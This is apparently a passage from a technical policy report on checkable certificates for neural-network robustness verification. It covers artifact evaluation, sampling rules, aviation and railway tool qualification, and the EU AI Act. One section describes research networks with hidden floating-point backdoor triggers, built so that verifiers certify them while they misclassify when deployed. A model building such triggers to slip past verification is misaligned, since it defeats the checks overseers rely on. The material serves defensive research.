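Verification conferences invite authors to submit an artifact, a package containing the software and data behind a paper. At CAV, a leading conference in the field, at least two committee members test each artifact. They check that it runs, then compare its results with the paper's claims and award badges. The 2026 rules in CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* make submission optional for every type of paper. The evaluation takes place after acceptance and doesn't affect it, so a paper with an invalid certificate could be denied a badge but would still be published.

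CAV advises authors whose experiments take days to offer a representative subset that runs in about eight hours on a laptop. For the first network in the table, the 658 timeouts alone took 183 hours of machine time, so the committee would see only a small part of the experiment.

Some conferences could accept certificates under their existing criteria. The criteria in SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation* include whether an artifact supports all of the paper's claims or only some. ETAPS's *ESOP, FASE and FoSSaCS Artifact Evaluation* requires "appropriate evidence of verification and validation" for its Functional badge.

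Machine-learning conferences rely more on disclosure. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist, which asks whether the paper gives a complete and correct proof of each theoretical result and enough information to reproduce the main experimental results. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code but doesn't require it, and answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

A verifier's unsat answer is a mathematical claim, but authors report it as an experimental result. A number in a table can therefore depend on 6,604 such claims without the proofs that a lemma would need. NeurIPS could fix this by extending its question about proofs to verifier answers. Its 100-megabyte limit on supplementary files would leave only 15 kilobytes for each of the 6,604 certificates, but authors could link to them, as NeurIPS already allows for large datasets.

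Neither CAV's artifact rules nor the NeurIPS checklist questions on proofs and reproducibility mention certificates. Reviewers can rerun a paper's verifier, which may reveal a wrong perturbation radius, a mistyped number or a result that depends on one machine. But a rerun will usually repeat any false unsat answer caused by a bug in the verifier.

### Very large proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians have already published results that depend on unsat answers, with far more data than a robustness paper would need. Biere notes that work on van der Waerden numbers in 2003 had no certificates. Certificates had begun to appear by 2014.

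One early example concerns the Erdős discrepancy problem. In an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, you can choose every second term, or every third, and so on, and add up the chosen terms from the start, stopping at any point. Erdős conjectured that for every such sequence and every limit, some sum of this kind is larger than the limit in absolute value. In 2014 Konev and Lisitsa used a SAT solver to prove this for a limit of 2. A sequence of 1,160 terms can keep all the sums between −2 and 2, but no sequence of 1,161 terms can. The solver's proof that 1,161 terms is impossible, in the DRUP format, took up about 13 gigabytes.

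The Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ have the same colour. When the problem is written as a logical formula, the triple 3, 4, 5 gives one clause requiring at least one of the numbers to be red and another requiring at least one to be blue. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The formula for 7,825 has about 19,000 clauses, but the proof that no colouring exists takes up 200 terabytes.

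Few people could download such a proof, so the researchers also released a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct it. In 2017 Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, who had not worked on the original result, confirmed the whole proof with a checker they had extracted from a Coq formalisation.

These cases show that size alone needn't prevent publication. Authors can publish a short file and let the reader's computer reconstruct the rest, as with activation pattern trees. But each mathematical result is a single statement that many people care about, which justified the effort of checking it. A certified accuracy consists of thousands of statements about individual pictures, and few readers care about any one of them. They need to know how many are wrong, which they can estimate by checking a sample.

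### How many certificates to require

Requiring certificates for every claim would be the simplest rule, but checking them could take 69 days for the first network alone. The rule would also block papers on transformers and other networks that no certificate format covers.

A random sample would be much cheaper. Suppose a share $p$ of a paper's unsat answers have no certificate that the checker would accept. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen answers all pass is

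$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 1\%$, this falls below 5% when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If 299 randomly chosen certificates all pass, the venue can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the answers are bad. The number of certificates needed barely depends on the size of the table. A table of 6,604 answers would need 288, and a table of a million would need 299.

The next table applies this to the network with 66.04% certified accuracy, assuming 15 minutes per certificate on a 64-core machine.

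| Certificates checked, all valid | Upper limit on the share of bad answers | Largest effect on certified accuracy | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 5.9 points | 8 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 3.3 points | 15 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 0.7 points | 75 hours |
| 6,604 | 0% | None | 69 days |

A 1% limit is strict enough for most purposes, because the test set is a sample of 10,000 images and the certified accuracy is already uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. But 299 certificates are too many to check for an artifact committee that expects to spend eight hours on a laptop, so someone would have to provide the computing time.

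The editors would have to choose the sample after the authors submitted a list of all their unsat answers, so that the authors couldn't pick the ones that were easiest to certify. The authors could then rerun the verifier with logging on for only the selected images. At 1,000 seconds each, 299 images would take at most 83 hours, or about a week if logging doubled the time. CAV already gives authors ten days between a paper's acceptance and the artifact deadline.

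Requiring every sampled certificate to pass would be too strict. At the activation pattern checker's acceptance rates of 93.7% to 99.4%, a sample of 299 would contain roughly two to 19 failures even if every answer were true. At 99.4%, the chance of no failures would be only 17%.

A venue could instead let authors lower the certified accuracy they report. If three of the 299 certificates failed, at most about 2.6% of the answers would be bad, with 95% confidence, and the authors could report that certificates support a certified accuracy of at least 64.3%. But if someone found a real counterexample to one of the answers, the authors should find the bug and recheck the whole table.

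Smaller studies could publish every certificate. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and verified only the first 100 test images, so a full set of certificates for one network at one radius would contain at most 100 files. But the certificates wouldn't make the result precise, because a certified accuracy near 66% measured on 100 images is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

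Requiring certificates only for a paper's main claims would focus checking on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a new verifier proves 100 of the images on which α,β-CROWN timed out for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, raising certified accuracy from 60.28% to 61.28%. A bug in the new technique might affect only those 100 answers. A random sample of 299 answers from the whole table would include about five of those 100. If ten of the 100 were false, the sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Checking all 100 would take 25 hours and could reveal every error.

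This rule lets authors decide what counts as a main claim and leaves the older results they compare against unchecked. A better rule would require every certificate for the answers that distinguish the new method, plus a random sample of the rest. Papers on unsupported networks could remain exempt if they stated that no certificates exist. A conference could first make this a condition for a badge, and later a condition of acceptance.

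### Probabilistic guarantees

Some robustness claims have no certificate of this kind because they don't rest on a proof for every input. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) contrasts the deterministic guarantees of verifiers with the probabilistic guarantee of randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common class. If the network would assign that class to a large enough share of noisy copies, no small change to the image can alter the result.

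For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the guaranteed radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58. It limits the overall Euclidean distance between the two images, instead of the largest change to any one pixel value, so the result isn't comparable with a certified accuracy at 2/255.

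The formula is exact, but the researchers can only estimate $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies. They therefore state a confidence level, such as 99.9% for each image. If 6,604 images passed at that level, up to about seven of the guarantees could be wrong on average, even if the software had no bugs. The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not to the original network.

A reviewer can test a randomized smoothing claim by drawing new noise and counting the votes again. This is better evidence than rerunning a verifier because the new sample is independent of the first, although a bug in the voting code would affect both counts. A venue should require the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the confidence level and the code instead of a certificate.

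Conformal prediction, which NNV uses on larger networks, gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability for inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as its calibration data. The guarantee allows rare violations, and an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random, could search for them. Papers that use this method should name the distribution and report the results separately from certified accuracy. SobolBox's unsat answers have no stated error probability, so papers should report them only as failed searches for a counterexample.

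## Certificates as evidence for regulators and safety assessors

Unlike a paper's reviewer, a safety assessor can keep a product out of service until the applicant supplies better evidence. Assessors also follow existing rules on when they may rely on a software tool. The aviation industry calls the process of meeting these rules tool qualification, and checkable certificates could change which tool must be qualified.

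### When a tool needs qualification

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It sets objectives, such as showing that the source code meets its requirements, and applicants collect evidence for each one. Its companion DO-333 covers formal methods, which supply some of that evidence through mathematical proof, and DO-330 (ED-215) covers tools. These are industry documents, not laws, and they get their official standing from texts such as *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, in which EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, accepts them as a means of complying with its regulations. Applicants may propose another means, but they must convince the authority that it is good enough.

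According to *FTP 1055*, a discussion paper from an aviation software user group, a tool needs qualification when nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires. An engineer who runs a neural network verifier during training to look for weaknesses doesn't need to qualify it, because no objective depends on the result. An applicant who submits the verifier's unsat answers as evidence needs to qualify it, unless something else confirms those answers.

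The amount of work depends on how serious a software failure would be and what an error in the tool could do. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, describes three kinds of tool error. A tool that generates code could put an error into the aircraft. A tool that checks something could miss an error that was already there. A missed error matters more if the applicant also used the tool's result to justify skipping other work. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* reproduces the resulting tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

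| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks, and its result justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier belongs in one of the last two rows. Suppose an applicant has a level B network that reads sensor data. If the applicant uses the verifier's unsat answers only to show that small sensor errors cannot change the output much, the verifier needs TQL-5. If the applicant also uses them to justify skipping a set of simulator runs, it needs TQL-4.

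At TQL-5, the applicant mainly has to show that the tool meets its operational requirements, without examining how its developers built it. Using certificates to qualify an 800-line checker instead of a 20,000-line verifier would therefore save less work than the difference in size suggests. The savings are much greater for code generators. In Pothon's analysis of level A software, a generator used alone needs TQL-1, but one paired with a separate checking tool can go unqualified, and the checking tool needs only TQL-5.

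For a verifier, the main benefit of certificates is better evidence. An applicant could test a verifier on a few hundred problems, meet TQL-5 and still submit a false unsat answer for a different network, as Marabou's failure on vision transformers in 2024 suggests. DO-333 also expects applicants to justify that their method is sound. According to the outline of a Dagstuhl seminar on qualifying formal tools, most practising engineers don't understand soundness well. With certificates, the applicant only has to explain why a short list of rules, such as the one for adding weighted inequalities, is valid, rather than how a GPU program searches millions of cases.

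### Moving the burden to the checker

DO-330 already covers the use of a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Applied to neural networks, the verifier would be the unqualified tool and the checker the qualified one. The applicant would submit the accepted certificates and the checker's qualification documents. If the applicant later switched to a faster verifier, the checker's qualification would still stand as long as the new verifier produced the same kind of certificate.

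NASA has explored this approach for conventional avionics software. Few formal methods tools had ever gone through qualification, so NASA, encouraged by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, commissioned a study that ran from 2014 to 2016. The researchers simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker, which is a program that tries to prove that a system can never reach a bad state (NASA, *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*). They also investigated whether an applicant could qualify a small proof checker instead of the model checker (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*). *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, a companion paper (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, 2017), presents the two approaches as separate case studies.

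The study shows that the idea fits the framework, but because it was a simulation, it doesn't show that an authority would accept the idea for a real aircraft. Tinelli, one of the researchers, also cautioned in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (2015) that certificates address only some of DO-330's objectives. A checker still needs documented requirements, tests and version control, even with a proof that its code is correct.

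### Objections an assessor could raise

An assessor would probably look first for faults that the verifier and checker share. Under DO-330, an applicant can guard against these by having different people develop the two tools or by using a different technical approach for each. Pothon adds that tools that share code, such as libraries, can't count as dissimilar, and that even writing both in the same scripting language may be a problem.

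Current neural network checkers would have difficulty passing this test. The activation pattern checker relies on Gurobi, which α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also use for some tasks. NeuralSAT's team designed both the certificate format and the checker, although DO-330 requires only separate staff for each tool, not separate organisations. The Imandra checker takes its constraints from Marabou, so an assessor might prefer an unverified checker that reads the network file with its own code.

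The assessor would also want to know which tests the certificate is supposed to replace. Pothon points out that verifying an unqualified code generator's output earns the applicant less credit than qualifying the generator, because it doesn't reduce the required testing. Even with a qualified checking tool, the applicant may have to verify running time, memory use and floating-point behaviour by other means. Similarly, a certificate for a neural network could replace robustness tests on the inputs it covers, but the applicant would still have to show that the software on the aircraft computes that network correctly and on time. The certificate also wouldn't establish that robustness is the right property to prove.

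Some cases will also lack certificates, because the verifier ran out of time or the checker rejected the file. An applicant who proves 940 of 1,000 required cases needs a plan for the other 60, such as retraining the network or limiting the conditions in which the aircraft may use it. The assessor should see all 1,000 cases, since they can't tell from 940 valid certificates alone that 60 are missing.

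Different authorities may reach different conclusions about certificates as evidence. Pothon wrote his paper as a personal view after an aviation software forum failed to agree on how to treat dissimilar tools. A company that built its case around certificates in 2026 would need to settle this with its authority before doing the work.

### How other industries classify tools

According to AdaCore, which makes development tools for safety-critical software, industries other than aviation could adopt DO-330 by declaring it applicable and setting their own criteria for when a tool needs qualification. Most have their own rules instead. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, EN 50128 and its successor EN 50716 cover railway software, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles.

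| Standard | How it would classify a verifier | What checked certificates could change |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | TQL-4 or TQL-5 | The checker needs qualification instead of the verifier |
| IEC 61508 | T2, a tool that can miss a fault but not create one | The check serves as a safeguard against tool failure |
| EN 50128 and EN 50716 | T2 | The check serves as a safeguard against tool failure |
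| ISO 26262 | By the harm its errors could do and the chance of catching them | The verifier could fall to the lowest level, which needs no qualification |

Certificates have the most direct benefit under ISO 26262. If a verifier's false unsat answer could leave a dangerous fault in a car and no later step would reveal it, the verifier gets the highest of three tool confidence levels and needs qualification. It gets the lowest level if a checker would almost certainly catch the false answer. The manufacturer then has to justify its confidence in the checker, which is a much smaller program.

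The word "qualification" also varies in meaning between standards. *FTP 1055* warns that in IEC 61508 it describes a level of quality that a tool must have before anyone uses it. A supplier that describes its checker as "qualified" to customers in several industries therefore needs to name the standard.

### Who demands proofs in railway work

Railway signalling is the usual example of an industry that already demands proofs from SAT solvers. An interlocking is a system that prevents signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. Engineers can express whether it could ever allow this as a logical formula, and an unsat answer means that it can't. Biere lists railway interlocking among the industrial applications in which certifying solver runs is mandatory, but he doesn't name an authority, standard or contract that requires it.

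Railway standards don't settle whether regulators should require checkable certificates. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi et al., 2026) describes formal methods as mandatory under EN 50128 for software at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. Bonvoisin's *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016) says the standard highly recommended them but still allowed processes based entirely on testing. Bonvoisin's account fits industry practice better, since some suppliers to RATP, which runs the Paris metro, developed their systems without formal proof. Even a requirement to use formal methods wouldn't by itself require a proof that a separate program can check.

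Railway assessors usually approve the tool. According to CLEARSY's *T2 certification for Atelier B*, the assessment body CERTIFER has approved Atelier B, a tool for developing software with proofs, for SIL 4 work. UNIFE, the European rail industry association, lists a similar approval from TÜV NORD for the verification tool Prover Certifier. A supplier can cite such an approval in its safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. The approval applies to the tool in general, whereas a certificate applies to one answer.

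Behnia, Mammar and colleagues proved that an existing interlocking on Paris metro line 3bis could not cause a derailment or collision. They had features added to a commercial proof engine so that it could provide what they call certified proofs, which engineers could use instead of testing in a SIL 4 assessment.

*Applying Verified Z3 Proof Checking to Ladder Logic Verification of Railway Interlockings*, by Bryant, Setzer and colleagues, describes a more recent project between Swansea University and Siemens Mobility. Siemens required Z3, a widely used solver, because of its certification status. Z3 writes proofs in its own version of the reverse unit propagation (RUP) format. The researchers couldn't find a checker that fitted, so they built one and proved its RUP part correct.

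The checker was tested on 19 proofs for an industrial interlocking with 75,000 true-or-false variables, and it accepted all of them. Six proofs from one verification method had about 29,000 steps each and took an average of 2 minutes 50 seconds to check. The other 13, from a more computationally demanding method, had over 500,000 steps each and took an average of 7 hours 50 minutes, or about 102 hours in total. That is a reasonable amount of time in an industry where, as Bryant and colleagues note, validating an interlocking typically involves weeks of testing.

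The project's researchers want the checker to become part of a toolchain approved for SIL 4, but it has no such approval yet. The version they ran doesn't fully check the steps that translate formulas into clauses, and engineers would still test the interlocking after the checker accepted the proof. Railway companies clearly value checked proofs, but the demand seems to come from individual customers and projects, not from a general rule.

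### What AI rules ask about robustness

DO-178C calls for engineers to trace source code back to written requirements, which isn't possible for the millions of weights in a trained network. EASA has therefore published a concept paper with separate guidance on machine learning. Under this guidance, which isn't legally binding, applicants should show that a trained model stays stable when its inputs change slightly.

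EASA and Collins Aerospace also studied formal methods as a source of this evidence in a research project called ForMuLA, which created no obligations. Their test case was remaining-life estimation, the task in Collins's VNN-COMP benchmark. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are responsible for a joint standard on machine learning, ARP6983 (ED-324). Like DO-178C, it can serve as an official means of compliance only if authorities recognise it.

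ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international standard published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Hardly any verifier could produce certificates when it came out, so companies have had to apply it with tools whose unsat answers nobody could check independently.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only legally binding text in this group. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also take suitable measures against inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer, the threat that local robustness addresses. The article doesn't mention mathematical proofs, checkable certificates or errors in verification tools. Elsewhere in the Act, "certificates" means approval documents.

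Details will come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Certificates would most likely enter EU law through these standards, because a standard on robustness could list them as acceptable evidence without any change to the Act.

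An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains, which the Act leaves to their own laws. Lawmakers only have to take its requirements into account when they write new rules for those sectors. As a result, the article largely doesn't apply directly to the industries with the most experience of formal proof.

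In most of the listed areas, providers assess their own systems, and an authority may examine the evidence only after something has gone wrong. A certificate would be especially useful then, because providers have to keep their technical documentation for ten years, and an authority could run a checker on an old certificate even if the verifier no longer worked. The authority would also need the exact network file and specification, so the provider should store all three together.

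Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405) have turned to audits of AI developers. Robustness certificates can't contribute much to audits of the largest models, because these are transformers, which no published certificate format supports, and because their users mostly care about properties that nobody has formally specified.

### A mandate or one accepted means of compliance

A regulator could refuse any robustness claim that relies on an unsat answer without a certificate. This would stop applicants from relying on unsound tools and give companies a reason to pay for better ones. But only a few research tools could meet the requirement today, mostly for ReLU networks with a few thousand neurons. Applicants might choose a less accurate network because it was easier to certify, or go back to testing.

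RATP's experience shows how a demanding customer can create a supply of tools. In 1993 it funded the industrial development of Atelier B, which supports the B method, where engineers prove that each version of a program follows from a more abstract one. In 1995 it required its supplier to use the method for the train protection software on the driverless line 14. According to ter Beek and colleagues, that software generated 27,800 proof obligations, or statements to be proved. Atelier B proved more than 90% of them automatically, and the engineers did no unit testing on the safety-critical parts. Bonvoisin reports that the software has needed no modification since it entered service in 1998.

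RATP couldn't keep requiring the B method, because in the early 2000s only two signalling suppliers used it and European procurement law required fair competition. Its tenders therefore asked for proof by B or by another method with "equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate. Some suppliers responded with techniques that involved no formal proof. RATP then paid for a proof toolchain that could work with software developed using such techniques and gave it to two suppliers. From 2010 it carried out some of the proofs itself.

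Bonvoisin writes that each time RATP used its own method, it found unsafe bugs that the validation phase had missed. He estimates that replacing validation tests with proofs cut the total validation workload by about 25%. He ran the RATP division responsible for this work, so his figures come from a committed supporter. Even so, his account suggests that an open clause protects competition but doesn't by itself make suppliers produce proofs. RATP got the proofs by paying for tools and doing part of the work.

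An aviation or medical regulator usually can't buy tools for the companies it supervises, which makes an early mandate harder to justify. Large customers can more easily do what RATP did. An aircraft manufacturer could require certificates in a contract for a neural network component and pay for the logging, without waiting for the law to change.

A mandate could also fix a format too early. EN 50128 came into force in 2001, but ter Beek and colleagues write that it didn't name model checking among the most relevant formal methods until the 2011 edition. Over a similar period, SAT solvers went from several competing proof formats to DRAT and then to more efficient alternatives. A 2027 law that named activation pattern trees could still be in force when verifiers had moved on to networks that those trees can't describe.

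Recognising certificates as one accepted means of compliance avoids most of these problems. The regulator could leave the file format open and set conditions for the checker instead. The checker would have to read the deployed network and the specification itself, confirm that the cases cover every input in the stated set, and share no critical code with the verifier. It would also have to handle rounding so that errors could make it reject a valid certificate but never accept an invalid one. Applicants without certificates would need other evidence for their unsat answers, such as a qualified verifier or agreement between two independent verifiers.

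Regulators also have experience managing changes of standard. In AMC 20-115D, EASA lets companies with established processes under the older DO-178B keep using them for new software if, among other conditions, those processes have no known deficiencies. A similar clause would let a manufacturer keep using an old certificate format until somebody found a flaw in it or its checker.

But applicants can ignore an optional route, as most solver developers do when a competition makes proofs voluntary. A regulator can make certificates more attractive by asking more of applicants who don't supply them. For example, an assessor could give bare unsat answers from an unqualified verifier no more weight than a failed search for counterexamples. This wouldn't force anyone to use a particular tool, but it would remove the advantage of claiming a proof that nobody else can check.

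## What a checked certificate adds to AI assurance and what it leaves open

Let $X$ be the set of inputs in the specification, such as all pictures within 2/255 of the frog, and let $F$ be the function that the checker reads from the network file. If the checker works correctly, an accepted certificate for local robustness proves that $F$ gives the original class a higher score than every other class on every input in $X$.

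A checked certificate shows that a mathematical model $F$ of a particular network satisfies a particular specification. In current certificate formats, $F$ works with exact numbers, unlike the program in the product. The person who wrote the specification chose the input set $X$ and the property to be proved. The result doesn't cover cameras, cars or users, so any conclusion about them needs further evidence.

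### What the certificate adds

A checked certificate protects people who rely on a robustness claim from bugs in the verifier and from developers who claim proofs they don't have. A carmaker that buys a network can also check the certificate without the supplier's verifier and use the result in a larger proof. Cordeiro and colleagues divide such a proof into three steps: showing that the network has some property, using that property to show that the network behaves acceptably together with the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs, and using that result to show that the whole program is safe. A certificate proves the first step, so nobody has to repeat it when the rest of the program changes. The certificate can also still be checked if the verifier is no longer available.

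These benefits matter more when AI tools write the verification code, as they did for Vibecheck. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes another such project. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the theory, prove it in the proof assistant Rocq and write a certifier, a program that tests whether an input is robust, in about 2,000 lines of Python. Rocq checks every proof step mechanically, so he audited only the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The Python program has no such proof. Murray compared part of it with an older, formally verified program, and the results matched exactly on three image networks. He also gave it robustness claims he knew to be false, and it rejected them all.

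Murray's project supports the argument that testing on known answers may catch enough errors. If developers have a trusted reference program and a set of false claims, they can test AI-written code quickly, and requiring certificates might add little.

But a tool can pass such tests without running its faulty code. α,β-CROWN made no mistakes in the 2025 competition on SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logical formulas with known answers. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran it on nine problems from that benchmark with its search for counterexamples switched off, so it had to rely on branch and bound. It returned unsat on two satisfiable formulas. In normal use, the search may find a counterexample before the faulty step runs.

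This evidence is preliminary because Tsao and Talbot tested only nine problems and used the tool's default settings, whereas its developers had used an optimisation solver in the competition. Still, a sound checker would have rejected any certificate for the two false answers, whatever caused them.

### Rounding in the deployed network

A deployed network rounds at every step, and its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, where they hold for every output the deployed network could produce. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly when deployed.

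Their method relies on a neuron that detects the type of arithmetic around it. One such neuron computes

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

One neuron outputs 1 in exact or 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 32-bit format can't store $2^{24}+1$. Researchers added this neuron to a network that reads handwritten digits and connected it to a backdoor that changes the network's answer whenever the neuron outputs 0. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

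Other versions detect the order of addition. The hardest one to catch sums 512 ones, a number $\omega$ so large that $\omega + 1$ rounds to $\omega$, and $-\omega$. The result is 512 if the ones are added before $\omega$, but 0 if $\omega$ is added first and $-\omega$ last, because each 1 is then lost in rounding. The order depends on the software library, the processor and how many pictures the network processes at once. On a GPU running PyTorch, one of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

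The researchers then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten set-ups, including three versions of β-CROWN, a core component of α,β-CROWN. A practically sound verifier should have proved none of the 100 test images robust.

| Trigger for the backdoor | Set-ups that missed it | Environments in which it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 | 32-bit or 64-bit, depending on the version |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
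| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

A certificate would not have revealed the network's failure in 32-bit arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the detector outputs 1 and the backdoor stays inactive, so an exact checker would correctly accept certificates for a network that misclassifies nearly every digit when deployed.

The attack requires control of the weights and some knowledge of the deployment environment, and its hardest trigger never fired in the tests. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would have to assume a great deal about the environment, ideally a fixed precision and order of operations. An ONNX file doesn't record that order, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that the software running the network may choose between several algorithms for the same layer. A company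 that wants a proof about its deployed network would therefore have to fix these details too.

Murray tested how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. His method uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input changes. If the margin at an image is larger than $L\epsilon$, no change of Euclidean size $\epsilon$ can reverse it. Murray attacked the older, formally verified program, which applies this test in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary networks at the usual radii, he found no certified test image that rounding made vulnerable. False claims appeared only at radii below about two millionths, which are too small to matter in practice.

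Murray then acted as an attacker, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracting its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. On a CIFAR-10 network with a similar change, he refuted 370 claims, or 7.9% of those the program had certified.

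His solution requires a margin above $L\epsilon + D$, where $D$ bounds the effect of rounding over all nearby images. The test rejects every claim he had refuted and takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. On the digit network, the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified falls only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment raises it to 27.52%. In 16-bit arithmetic the test certifies nothing. It also assumes standard rounding, which some accelerators don't follow.

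Existing certificate formats could use the same idea without new proof rules, by changing only the required margin in the specification. If someone shows that every output of the deployed network stays within $\tau$ of its exact value for all inputs in the set, then a certificate that the exact margin is always above $2\tau$ also covers the deployed network. For a network with a hidden trigger, a correct $\tau$ would be so large that no certificate could exist, so the network would rightly go uncertified.

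### Whether the property is the right one

Users rarely encounter the failures that local robustness rules out. Tsao and Talbot mention a stop sign that a network misreads because of stickers or unusual brightness. Brightening the frog picture by ten steps out of 255 changes every pixel value by five times the 2/255 radius, but a person would still see the same frog. Specifications can describe some larger changes, such as a rotation by a limited angle, but a certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover them.

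*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the standard property, where ℓp is a family of ways to measure the size of a change. It argues that models in security-critical uses must at least resist small changes, and that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence is followed by a new attack. These are good reasons to reject a network that fails the test, but they don't show that a network that passes is safe.

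A robust answer can also be wrong. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, and each of its answers could have a valid certificate. Murray trained a network to classify particle-physics data, and the exact test certified 82.88% of the 500,000 test inputs as robust. Only 62.69% of the inputs were both certified and correctly classified, so the network was provably robust but wrong on about a fifth of them.

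Properties written by domain experts are more useful. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for its networks. Under one of them, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A certificate for this property rules out a failure that a pilot would care about. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, which is why engineers use a neural network for that task.

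Translating a sensible rule into numbers can introduce errors. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that can only be "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 or 1. Verifiers usually allow every value in between, so they may report a violation at 0.97, a value the input can never take. For text classifiers, a box around the numbers that represent a sentence may contain few other sentences or none, in which case the certificate covers hardly anything a user could type.

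### New inputs

A new photograph will almost never lie within 2/255 of a test image. A certified accuracy of 66.04% therefore estimates how often the verifier would succeed on new images, but does not prove robustness for any one of them. The estimate depends on the new images resembling the test images. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy differed by 6% between platforms once the comparison included camera noise and image processing.

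Researchers can't prove that small changes to an input never change a network's answer. If you gradually turn a picture of a frog into a picture of a truck, the answer has to switch at some point, and the pictures on either side of the switch are nearly identical. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an alternative that allows such switches only near the boundary between classes, where the network is unsure.

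Another option is to test each input as it arrives and send the uncertified ones to a person or a backup system. Murray's test is fast enough for this. On handwritten digits it certifies 95.5% of the test images, so the backup would rarely be needed. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 18.9%, so about four in five images would go to the person or backup system.

Certificates are most convincing for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, so a single property can cover a whole region of flight conditions instead of tiny neighbourhoods around known examples.

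### The scale gap

Networks with checked certificates are tiny compared with current language models. The table compares them by number of parameters, which are the weights and constants learned during training.

| Network | Parameters | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Marabou's certificates, with 300 ReLUs per network |
| Largest network in a benchmark for software verifiers that model rounding | 170,000 | The verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems |
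| Largest network tested with activation pattern trees | 1.7 million | Checked certificates for exact arithmetic |
| Largest network in Murray's tests | About 4.2 million | Robustness that accounts for 32-bit rounding |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | A VNN-COMP benchmark, without checked certificates |
| Largest image classifiers with Lipschitz bounds | About a billion | Robustness in exact arithmetic |
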